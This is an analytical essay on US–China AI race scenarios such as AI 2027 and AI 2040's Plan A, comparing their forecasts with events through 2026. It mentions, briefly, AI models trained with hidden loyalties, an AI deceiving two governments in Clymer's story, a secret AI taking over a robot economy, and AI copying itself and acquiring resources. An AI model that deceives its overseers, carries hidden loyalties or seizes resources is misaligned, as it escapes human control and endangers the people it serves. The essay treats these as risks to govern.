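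Other research suggests that similar checks are possible. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, identify ten methods. A country can use some of them alone, while others require it to admit inspectors or agree on special hardware. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could probably verify compliance with rules on datacentre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilots and early components for proving, for example, that certain chips are running models and not training them.

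Alexander expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years. On either estimate, if governments start in 2029, research could easily be due to resume before the monitoring works. They would then have to extend the halt or rely on weaker checks.

### Why a hidden datacentre falls behind

In one branch of the scenario, China signs the treaty but hides some chips, and its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. AI Futures Project told readers that the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them in AI research. The secret project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the world's research compute. In a reply under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), the authors put the project's compute at about a thirtieth of what a leading company had before the deal.

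How much that matters depends on how much AI research relies on compute rather than talent. A secret team could work as fast as a leading company if research needed only talented people, but would take 30 years to do one year of the company's work if speed depended entirely on compute. The scenario's estimate lies between these extremes. A commenter interpreted the branch to mean that the secret project would reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why one year's work should take more than ten years. The authors answered that compute is a key driver of progress.

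Inspectors don't have much room for error, though. If they missed 3% of the chips instead of 1.5%, the secret project would have twice as much compute. If that halved the time the project needed, counting from 2030, it would finish in about 2037, three years before the treaty is due to produce an aligned superintelligence. The speedup might be smaller, since progress doesn't depend only on compute. AI 2040 also says inspectors would very likely detect a project as big as the one in the scenario. It predicts that by 2040, better technology, such as lie detectors, will make people very confident that no such project exists. One author considers such lie detectors about two-thirds likely in this scenario.

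Publishing research helps the secret project too. The transparency plan's "very rough" guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. The figure falls to 47% if researchers work inside a secure area and auditors publish edited reports, and to 14% if nobody inside can leave or send anything out. The plan still favours publication because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. It limits the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms and getting most progress from bigger datacentres, which a secret project can't copy.

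That approach fails if someone finds an algorithm that can produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter on the announcement wanted to make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about such an algorithm and could each run it secretly. Publishing it would be worse, because anyone could run it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team still has substantial uncertainty about secret projects and that its members had different intuitions about them.

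A country that cheats and gets caught also risks losing its declared compute. Under a policy called mutually assured compute destruction, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's sites are exposed to the other's army. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, Chinese forces move to seize the American sites, and America destroys its chips.

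This should deter a country from leaving the treaty openly, but it may not deter it from hiding chips, since a hidden reserve would be worth much more once the big datacentres were gone. A country that expected the treaty to fail would have good reason to keep such a reserve.

### Letting other developers catch up

Aschenbrenner wanted a single American project that kept its methods secret, and in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 the American companies are merged. Under Plan A, the methods are published and developers in many countries are allowed to approach the frontier.

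AI 2040 does this partly to guard against what a small group could do with the best AI. A company could train hidden loyalties into a model, or a government could order it to. Such loyalties are harder to hide if people can inspect the training, and easier to escape if people can choose among similar models from several countries. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, list avoiding this concentration of power among the plan's aims, along with solving alignment and sharing AI's benefits.

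Publication also weakens one motive for racing. In 2026, a company might develop a model whose reasoning people can't read because it expects a competitor to do so first. Under Plan A, competitors would see the method immediately and could copy it, so the company would lose safety without gaining a lasting advantage. Outside researchers could also check companies' arguments that their models are safe. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would make alignment rules much simpler to work out and enforce.

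However, publication probably can't slow research by itself. A commenter on the announcement reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had conceded in a podcast that publication might even attract researchers, because they like to publish their discoveries. Dean said the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come mainly from regulation.

The danger is much greater if the treaty fails. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams and better information about rivals usually make a race riskier, and Plan A increases both. This hardly matters while the treaty lasts, because the governments decide how fast everyone can go. If it breaks down, many well-informed developers will be close together near the frontier, and no one will have a lead that gives them time for safety work. One commenter objected that the number of companies that might build superintelligence could rise from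 one to dozens. Destroying the datacentres is supposed to prevent this, so the plan relies heavily on both sides carrying out that threat.

### What China does in the other plans

The scenario also sketches four alternatives, which Timewell summarises:

| Plan | What the United States does | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slows down under a verified treaty | Partner and possible cheat |
| B | Leads a coalition that sabotages Chinese AI | Target |
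| C | Spends some of its lead on safety | Pursuer |
| D | Races at full speed | Competitor |
| S | Joins an indefinite halt | Partner |

Plan B tries to gain time by slowing China. If America had a six-month lead and sabotage cut China's speed by 40%, as cyberattacks eventually do in AI 2027, America would have ten months before China caught up. But sabotage gives China a reason to retaliate and makes a later agreement harder. It also works only while America can still get into Chinese systems.

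Plan C uses America's existing lead for safety work, much as Aschenbrenner proposed. It needs no agreement from Beijing, but the work has to be finished before China catches up. The authors wrote their detailed alignment roadmap for Plan C, which gives researchers much less time than Plan A. Under Plan D, America sets aside none of its lead for safety.

Plan S is the strongest alternative to Plan A, and one of the authors told a commenter that it might be better. It removes the immediate danger from new models, but the authors mainly worry that the halt would collapse, perhaps within a decade, and the race would resume. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades but expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants people to use whatever time a treaty gives them. Someone who expects the treaty to last, or who doubts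 that human-level AIs can safely help with alignment, should prefer Plan S.

A commenter suggested making the halt sturdier by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding them could take 10 to 20 years, leaving time for a new agreement if the first failed. An author thought this might be as good as Plan A, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would then give their owner a real advantage. The commenter replied that in such a world, spies would probably find the chips and one of the great powers would bomb them. He also expected a secret AI to be less dangerous without the huge robot economy that Plan A would build and the AI could take over.

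### Would the two governments sign?

The US lead in AI makes the deal attractive to Beijing but unattractive to Washington. In AI 2027's race ending, the President refuses a similar offer because America is winning, whereas Plan A assumes a wiser president. Plan A expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike total transparency, since companies would lose their secrets, including to a rival state. A commenter also warned that a halt would crash the stock market and turn industry against the deal.

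Alexander replies that governments look for plans in a crisis, and that opponents of Plan A should say what they would want a frightened government to do instead. This is a reasonable argument for having the plan ready, but it doesn't show that a president would choose it over sabotage or a faster race. Some preparations don't require a president who would choose Plan A. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends using the American government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In his blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of computing power falls about 30% a year.

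Another commenter noted that the scenario separates the interests of the American President, Congress and the AI companies but treats China as a single actor. A deal that makes ordinary Chinese people rich could still weaken the Communist Party's hold on them, and Xi Jinping would decide whether to sign. Someone replied that Chinese leaders would lose even more power, and perhaps their lives, if America won the race. This argument would persuade them only if they thought an American victory was likely and near.

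Even two willing governments would need a way to settle disagreements. A critical essay on LessWrong, *AI 2040*, argues that the deal has no decision procedures. The plan explains in detail how each government would see what the other is doing. But after seeing the same test results, one might think a new model is safe while the other wants to ban it. Giving each government a veto would protect both from recklessness, but it would also let one hold up progress for unrelated reasons, such as a dispute over Taiwan.

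### Testing a policy by writing it as a story

AI 2040 can fairly be called a wish about American decisions, which it presents as recommendations plausible enough to aim for. It forecasts how China, companies and technology would respond if America chose well, and those forecasts could be wrong. The economic forecasts may be the weakest. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the authors overly optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive much slower growth.

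*AI 2040* presents its plan as a story, on the grounds that broad ideas such as doom or utopia let people skip the steps in between. Kokotajlo discussed the method, called *scenario scrutiny*, with Lawfare. A writer assumes that a policy has passed, then describes what follows year by year, including how opponents react. The story therefore has to show inspectors finding the chips, a step that a policy paper could reduce to "verify compliance." The inspectors miss 1.5% of the chips, which limits how long the treaty can safely last.

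A detailed story also gives critics more to check. When one commenter objected that Mongolia has too little electricity for America's datacentres, an author replied that the plan included building power stations there too.

Another commenter, who doubted that governments could hold back new algorithms, replied with his own scenario. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about its training data, and academics suspect its model has become smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean datacentre is harming fish. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody protests. Later, tests suggest the technique may make models more inclined to scheme. The President, who is also busy with a war and an environmental conference, then has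 to press other leaders into an agreement. The commenter concludes that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by no more than half, and would have more success controlling chips and factories.

Neither his story nor Plan A is a prediction, but his story tests a part of the plan that the authors tend to leave untested because they assume the United States will make good decisions. They have asked for scenarios about less desirable plans that might be easier to carry out, and one of those could start with a president who rejects the treaty.

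## How the rivalry in the stories compares with events

By December 2026, readers could check part of *AI 2027* and the earliest dates in *Situational Awareness* against events. Both make specific claims about how much compute China has, how far behind its models are, what its spies can steal, and how each government organises its AI industry. Their numbers have been more accurate than their predictions of what the two governments would do.

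### China's share of compute

*AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. For August 2027, it gives the United States 70% and China 10%. The research group Epoch AI has the best public estimates. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

China's share of AI compute is lower when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and that their share had been falling. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

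Smuggling explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates its scale in two ways. One adds up the cases in indictments and news reports and scales up the total, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. Together they give a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, so adding it brings the ownership figure to roughly 8%. The evidence is mostly allegations. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

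A third way to measure China's share is by electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts. The figure is probably this high because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. *Compute Forecast* assumes, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, that this share will rise to about 15% by 2031. The 12% in *AI 2027* is a little high by any of these measures, but it is a good forecast.

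In the scenario, China also relies on smuggled chips, older chips and its own chips, as it does in reality. Aschenbrenner didn't know how many advanced chips China could make, and it hasn't been able to make many so far. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

In *AI 2027*, more than 80% of China's new AI chips go to one guarded zone. The nearest real comparison, Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's datacentre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. In the scenario, hawks in Beijing also want to move against Taiwan to cut off America's chips. Epoch's model of a Taiwan crisis suggests that this would hurt China more than the United States, because China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in semiconductor supply.

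### How far behind Chinese models are

In *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026, and in Clymer's story the gap is seven months. Epoch AI measures the real gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Late in 2026 the gap was still six or seven months, though Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to nine. Aschenbrenner hoped for a two-year lead, which is longer than any America has had on this index.

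A difference of a month or two in these estimates means little. Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model scored 145.3 on the index, with a confidence interval of 141.9 to 148.4. In 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were eight points and about four months behind closed ones. At that rate, Qwen3's confidence interval alone spans about three months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of open-weight models with those of closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, looked for an older closed model that did about as well as each open-weight one, and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four months behind on those tasks. On longer simulated attacks,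 which AISI treats as weaker evidence, it was almost seven months behind. For open-weight models released during most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Both open models in AISI's 2026 results are Chinese, so the result is relevant to the rivalry. But AISI compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and it warns against applying the result to other abilities.

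The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of skills and found a bigger gap. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, based on tests of hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

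CAISI rates each model's ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, DeepSeek would succeed about 7% of the time.

According to DeepSeek, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The model did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and worse on others, including some non-public ones that would be hard for a developer to train for. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so its estimate deserves more weight.

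Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. The Stanford figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the best American model 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage gap means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. But the scores work much like chess ratings, so people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons.

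El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model for a fraction of the cost. Businessweek also asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, and Kimi K3's cost $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. A test that most models pass is useful for comparing their prices but can't show which model is more capable.

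Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

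The evidence supports an American lead of about four to eight months, so *AI 2027*'s forecast of six months was a good one. But these tests mostly compare public models, while the lead in *AI 2027* is between the best systems inside each company. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is larger. Each month of lead will also matter more if AI speeds up research as much as it does in the story.

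### Stolen weights, stolen secrets and copied answers

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model. This doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, in which China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The lack of a known case is also only weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a company might not notice a theft and a government that noticed one might not disclose it.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that most Chinese AI companies let anyone download the weights of their best models. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American firms that run Chinese models on local servers. Of the scenarios in the earlier sections, only "Take-off", from the Centre for Future Generations, makes a Chinese company's published models important to the plot.

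Theft of trade secrets is better documented. Linwei Ding is the Google engineer in Aschenbrenner's example who pasted files into Apple's Notes app. According to the US Department of Justice, a federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described the chips and software behind Google's AI datacentres. They would help someone build a datacentre for training models, but did not contain a finished model. Economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government, but a conviction doesn't prove that the government directed the theft.

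A third method, *distillation*, trains a model on the outputs of another model, which transfers some of the other model's ability without copying its weights. The most detailed public accusation comes from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic was describing its own competitors, and it accused the firms, not the Chinese state. Heffernan reports that Moonshot later faced further accusations, which also covered its alleged use of restricted American chips, and that China's embassy called them entirely unfounded.

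Distillation may greatly shorten America's lead. Heffernan cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that America's advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute would give it a 13-month lead if nobody distilled its models. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months. Nobody can check the 13-month figure directly, because it is calculated for a world without distillation.

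If the estimate is roughly right, distillation has already shortened America's lead by about as many months as the theft of Agent-2 does in *AI 2027*. But unlike a country with stolen weights, a company that distils a model needs continued access to its answers and can't easily learn what the model refuses to do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which is plausible because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests. Distillation would also help much less in an intelligence explosion if the leading company used its best model only internally, as OpenBrain often does.

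### Many Chinese companies and no American Project

In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, and its best researchers gradually join one collective. Nothing like this had happened publicly by December. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, compared with three leading American ones. The Chinese developers include technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek.

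Some Chinese AI companies are moving further from state ownership. Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI (2026) reports that the company's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by July. A government about to merge its AI companies could still let them sell shares first, but that would make the merger harder.

Beijing does direct the companies in other ways. An article by Wall Street Journal reporters in Mint (2026) describes Beijing's alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically. Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had. In this case, fear of falling behind led Beijing to pressure the companies but not to merge them, and they still compete with one another.

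The United States has no national project either, although one that started as late as 2028 would still fit Aschenbrenner's dates. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, but no such programme was publicly known by December 2026. The government has taken three smaller roles.

For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI had access to leading American models with their safeguards switched off. This resembles the national security tests in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which are compulsory.

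In June 2026, the government also issued an order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models. This is a strong intervention in a private company's business, but it only limits who can use the models, whereas Aschenbrenner's Project would direct the research and decide when to stop.

The third role is more like that of a referee. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and leaves all six companies competing, unlike the merger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

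### Talks without a slowdown

The two governments began formal talks earlier than they do in the stories. In *AI 2027*, a few American diplomats study a treaty in August 2027, and in *AI 2040* the two countries agree on a halt in 2029. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing's statement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

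The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help in a crisis like the one in Clymer's story, where an AI deceives each government about the other's plans. But it doesn't limit what anyone may build, and a verified slowdown would need inspections that the announcement did not include. In October, El Financiero noted that neither government seemed willing to slow down, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown. In December, Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* about still asking people in Washington how large a lead America would need before slowing down, and getting no clear answer.

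In both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, China is losing and wants a treaty. In September 2026, China was behind, but its foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy against a rival. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace together with continued limits on chip exports to China. But the Chinese leaders in the scenarios want a pause that binds both sides. Nobody had publicly offered China such a pause, so its reaction to Amodei's proposal doesn't show how it would respond to a deal like Plan A.

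### Is China racing to superintelligence?

All the plots in which China steals a model or refuses to stop depend on its government wanting advanced AI badly enough to take great risks for it. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they mean different things by a race. The word could mean that China is trying to catch up in an important industry, or that its government is trying to build superintelligence first because it expects the winner to dominate everyone else.

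Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts the second description. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the evidence doesn't show China already racing for that kind of decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his list of the assumptions behind the strong version of the race, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point.

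In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the USCC's call for a Manhattan Project and found that the commission had given little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. A recommendation that large needed more evidence. The commission's more recent *Two Loops* (2026) still says the countries are in a contest over AI, but it describes "divergent national strategies" and argues that China's open models reinforce its dominance in industry.

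Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers pursue other kinds of progress because of the constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities. If the chip shortage is the main reason, a China with plenty of chips might behave much more like the one in *AI 2027*, but if Beijing prefers useful products to superintelligence, more chips might not change its course.

China's decisions about chips suggest that superintelligence is not its overriding priority. Epoch AI notes in *Diversion and resale* that after Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. A government in a desperate race for superintelligence would probably have bought every chip it could. China may have been protecting Huawei's sales to build a stronger domestic chip industry, which would make sense if it expected the contest to last many years. *Superintelligence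 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which leaves open the possibility that it will be later.

Mint reports that in September 2026 a top Chinese official called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. China has defended its pace of development and is interested in more than applications. Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. Amadori and colleagues also list Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

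These statements show that China takes the rivalry seriously and that some of its companies have very ambitious goals, but not that the state plans to reach superintelligence first. An official could call AI the main battleground while thinking of factories, exports and weapons, and Tang was speaking for one company. Qian warns against treating Chinese ambitions as achievements, and it is just as easy to mistake a company's ambitions for the government's.

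Chinese officials also discuss the danger of losing control of AI. Their 2025 safety framework warned of sudden leaps in intelligence after which AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. Xi told a conference in July that AI must always remain under human control, then criticised countries that put their own security above that of others. Some engineers at Chinese companies told the reporters that an existential threat seemed distant because their models were still behind. Tang promised to spend billions of dollars on what he called "extreme safety governance".

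I think the sceptics are right about what the public evidence shows so far. China's leaders want to catch up, and they push companies to match American advances, but they have not pooled the country's compute or bought every chip on offer. A secret project could exist, although one large enough to compete would need many chips and a lot of electricity. The sceptics' evidence is a weaker guide to 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027*'s General Secretary also hesitates for years before he commits fully, so a sudden change after another shock like Mythos would be consistent with both the story and events so far.

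*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The predictions it graded involve China little, because China becomes important to the plot only in mid-2026, but a slower pace would delay China's actions in the story. China's theft of Agent-2 comes 22 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, it would come after about 34 months, in early 2028.

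| Element | Claim in the stories | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of AI compute | 12% in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | About 10% by location, and just over 5% by ownership without smuggled or rented chips | Close, a little high |
| US lead | Six months in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Six to seven months (Epoch AI, many benchmarks), four to seven (AISI, hacking, open against closed models), eight (CAISI, five subjects) | Accurate |
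| State theft of weights | China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 (*AI 2027*) | No public case, though there is a conviction for stealing trade secrets and detailed accusations of distillation | Not yet due |
| Merged Chinese project | Begins in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Dozens of competing developers, under some pressure from Beijing | Wrong so far |
| US government project | Under way between late 2026 and 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Testing, limits on foreign access and a voluntary accord | Too early to judge |
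| Talks | China seeks a treaty when it is losing (*AI 2027*, *AI 2040*) | A dialogue and an incident channel, while China rejects American calls to slow down | Talks came early, but China's role differs |

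## Whether stories about a race encourage the race

Critics worry that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* could become *self-fulfilling prophecies*, predictions that come true because people act on them. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin the bank in this way, because depositors who believe the rumour rush to take their money out. If China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, as the public evidence suggests, Americans who read that it is may help to start the race.

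The objection is that a story persuades American officials that China is racing. The officials then speed up American AI development, or drop precautions that slow it down. China's leaders see this, decide they have to keep up, and speed up too.

### What has to be true

To persuade officials, a story has to reach them and contain something they didn't already believe. Many of them already believed in a race, so race stories may have more influence on what they think winning is worth than on whether they think they have a rival. *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that by then it was commonplace in the world's capitals to think that the leader in AI would rule the world. More than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and China had set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. An official who knew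 this would learn little from Aschenbrenner's essay about whether China was competing. The essay's newer claim was that the winner would have a superintelligence within a few years, which could defeat anyone without one.

Officials who want to speed up AI development can pay for datacentres or power stations, but removing rules is cheaper. American senators and lobbyists quoted in Lawfare used competition with China mostly as an argument against regulating AI. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

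China's leaders have to notice the American change and see it as a race to superintelligence, not ordinary business competition. They also need some way to respond. With about a tenth of the world's compute, China can't quickly match American datacentres, but it could merge its companies, spy more or demand less safety testing.

There is little evidence so far that stories about a race encourage the race. If *AI 2027* were helping its own scenario come true, the effect should appear in what governments do, since a story can't change how many chips Huawei can make. Its forecasts of compute and of the American lead have held up well, but China hasn't publicly merged its AI companies and the United States has no national project. This is only weak evidence, because twenty months is a short time for a government to change course.

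The objection can matter even without its last part, because if American officials drop precautions, wrongly believing that China is close behind, an accident becomes more likely even if Beijing does nothing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They worry that developers will cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict will become more likely. They accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambitions, and they look for other ways to describe the rush that would encourage collaboration.

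### How Beijing might learn to race

In his reply to Aschenbrenner, the political commentator Richard Hanania focuses on China's reaction. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence will arrive by about 2027 and bring a military advantage. He then argues that Americans who draw Beijing's attention to AI do harm whether alignment is hard or easy. If it is hard, America can slow down on its own as long as China isn't interested in AI. Otherwise, America must either reach an agreement with Beijing or enter a race that could kill even the winner. If alignment is easy, China is a threat only if it takes AI seriously, in which case it might win the race.

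The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this worry with Aschenbrenner. According to Hanania, Aschenbrenner acknowledged a tough trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania expects that they will, but thinks it won't help. In his view, if American policymakers start to treat AI as mainly a matter of national security, Chinese officials will copy them, even if Xi Jinping never reads the essay.

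This prediction relies on a distinction from political science. Officials can follow a *logic of consequences*, working out which policy would best serve their goals, or a *logic of appropriateness*, looking at what people in similar positions are doing. Hanania thinks governments often follow the logic of appropriateness, and his best example is genetics. Some Western supporters of genetic enhancement predicted that China would breed cleverer citizens to gain power. Instead, after an outcry among Western ethicists, China imprisoned He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited baby, for three years. Hanania also traces China's one-child policy to Western alarm about population growth.

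These examples show that China has borrowed Western ideas, but Hanania chose them to make that point. They don't show that Beijing would have ignored AI without an American example. China set its 2030 goal seven years before Aschenbrenner published his essay. It has also had stronger reasons to compete than an essay, including the American export controls of 2022 and Anthropic's release of Mythos, after which Beijing pushed its companies to catch up. Mythos finds security flaws automatically, which would worry most governments regardless of the stories told about it.

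The imitation argument better explains what goal China might race toward. A country can pursue leadership in AI through factories, exports and phone apps without holding the much more specific belief that the first superintelligence will decide the whole competition. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the story of a race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues suspect that some of these people believe the story and that others exaggerate. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and have an interest in policies that help them compete.

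Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if this story becomes widely accepted. America could then lose the race, or the two countries could go to war over who was ahead. Earlier arms races carried both dangers, but AI adds the possibility that humans lose control of the technology itself.

### Whose survival is at stake

*Against Aschenbrenner* uses *securitisation theory* to explain how an essay could affect policy. The theory describes how some issues come to count as matters of survival while others remain ordinary politics. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the existence of a country or some other group. If the relevant audience accepts this, measures that would normally be out of the question start to seem justified. For example, governments confined people to their homes because of Covid-19, but they have left life much as usual during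 many other disease outbreaks.

The essay also describes a hypothetical coal power station near a border whose air pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station, but it might well bomb the launch site of a missile that killed five people there. Intent surely explains some of the difference, but the number of deaths does not, so how people classify the danger must matter too.

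The group under threat is usually a nation, but it can be all of humanity, which theorists call *macrosecuritisation*. Nathan Sears examined ten such cases in his 2023 doctoral thesis, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*'s summary of the thesis, the attempts failed when governments cared more about protecting the nation than everyone. In the 1940s, for example, the great powers worried more about losing a nuclear arms race than about what the weapons could do to humanity. The essay counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

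*Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, by the essay's count. It uses the word "existential" seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about AI's danger to humanity. Counting words is crude, but the result fits Aschenbrenner's argument, in which theft by China is the scenario that worries him most.

The essay's best point is about the American lead. Aschenbrenner wants a national effort to build that lead and then use part of it to work on safety. To start that effort, he has to convince officials that the country's survival depends on staying ahead, and anyone who later wanted to slow it down would have to convince the same officials that the country could safely wait. That could be hard even with a real lead, since during the Cold War American officials believed they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles when they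 weren't.

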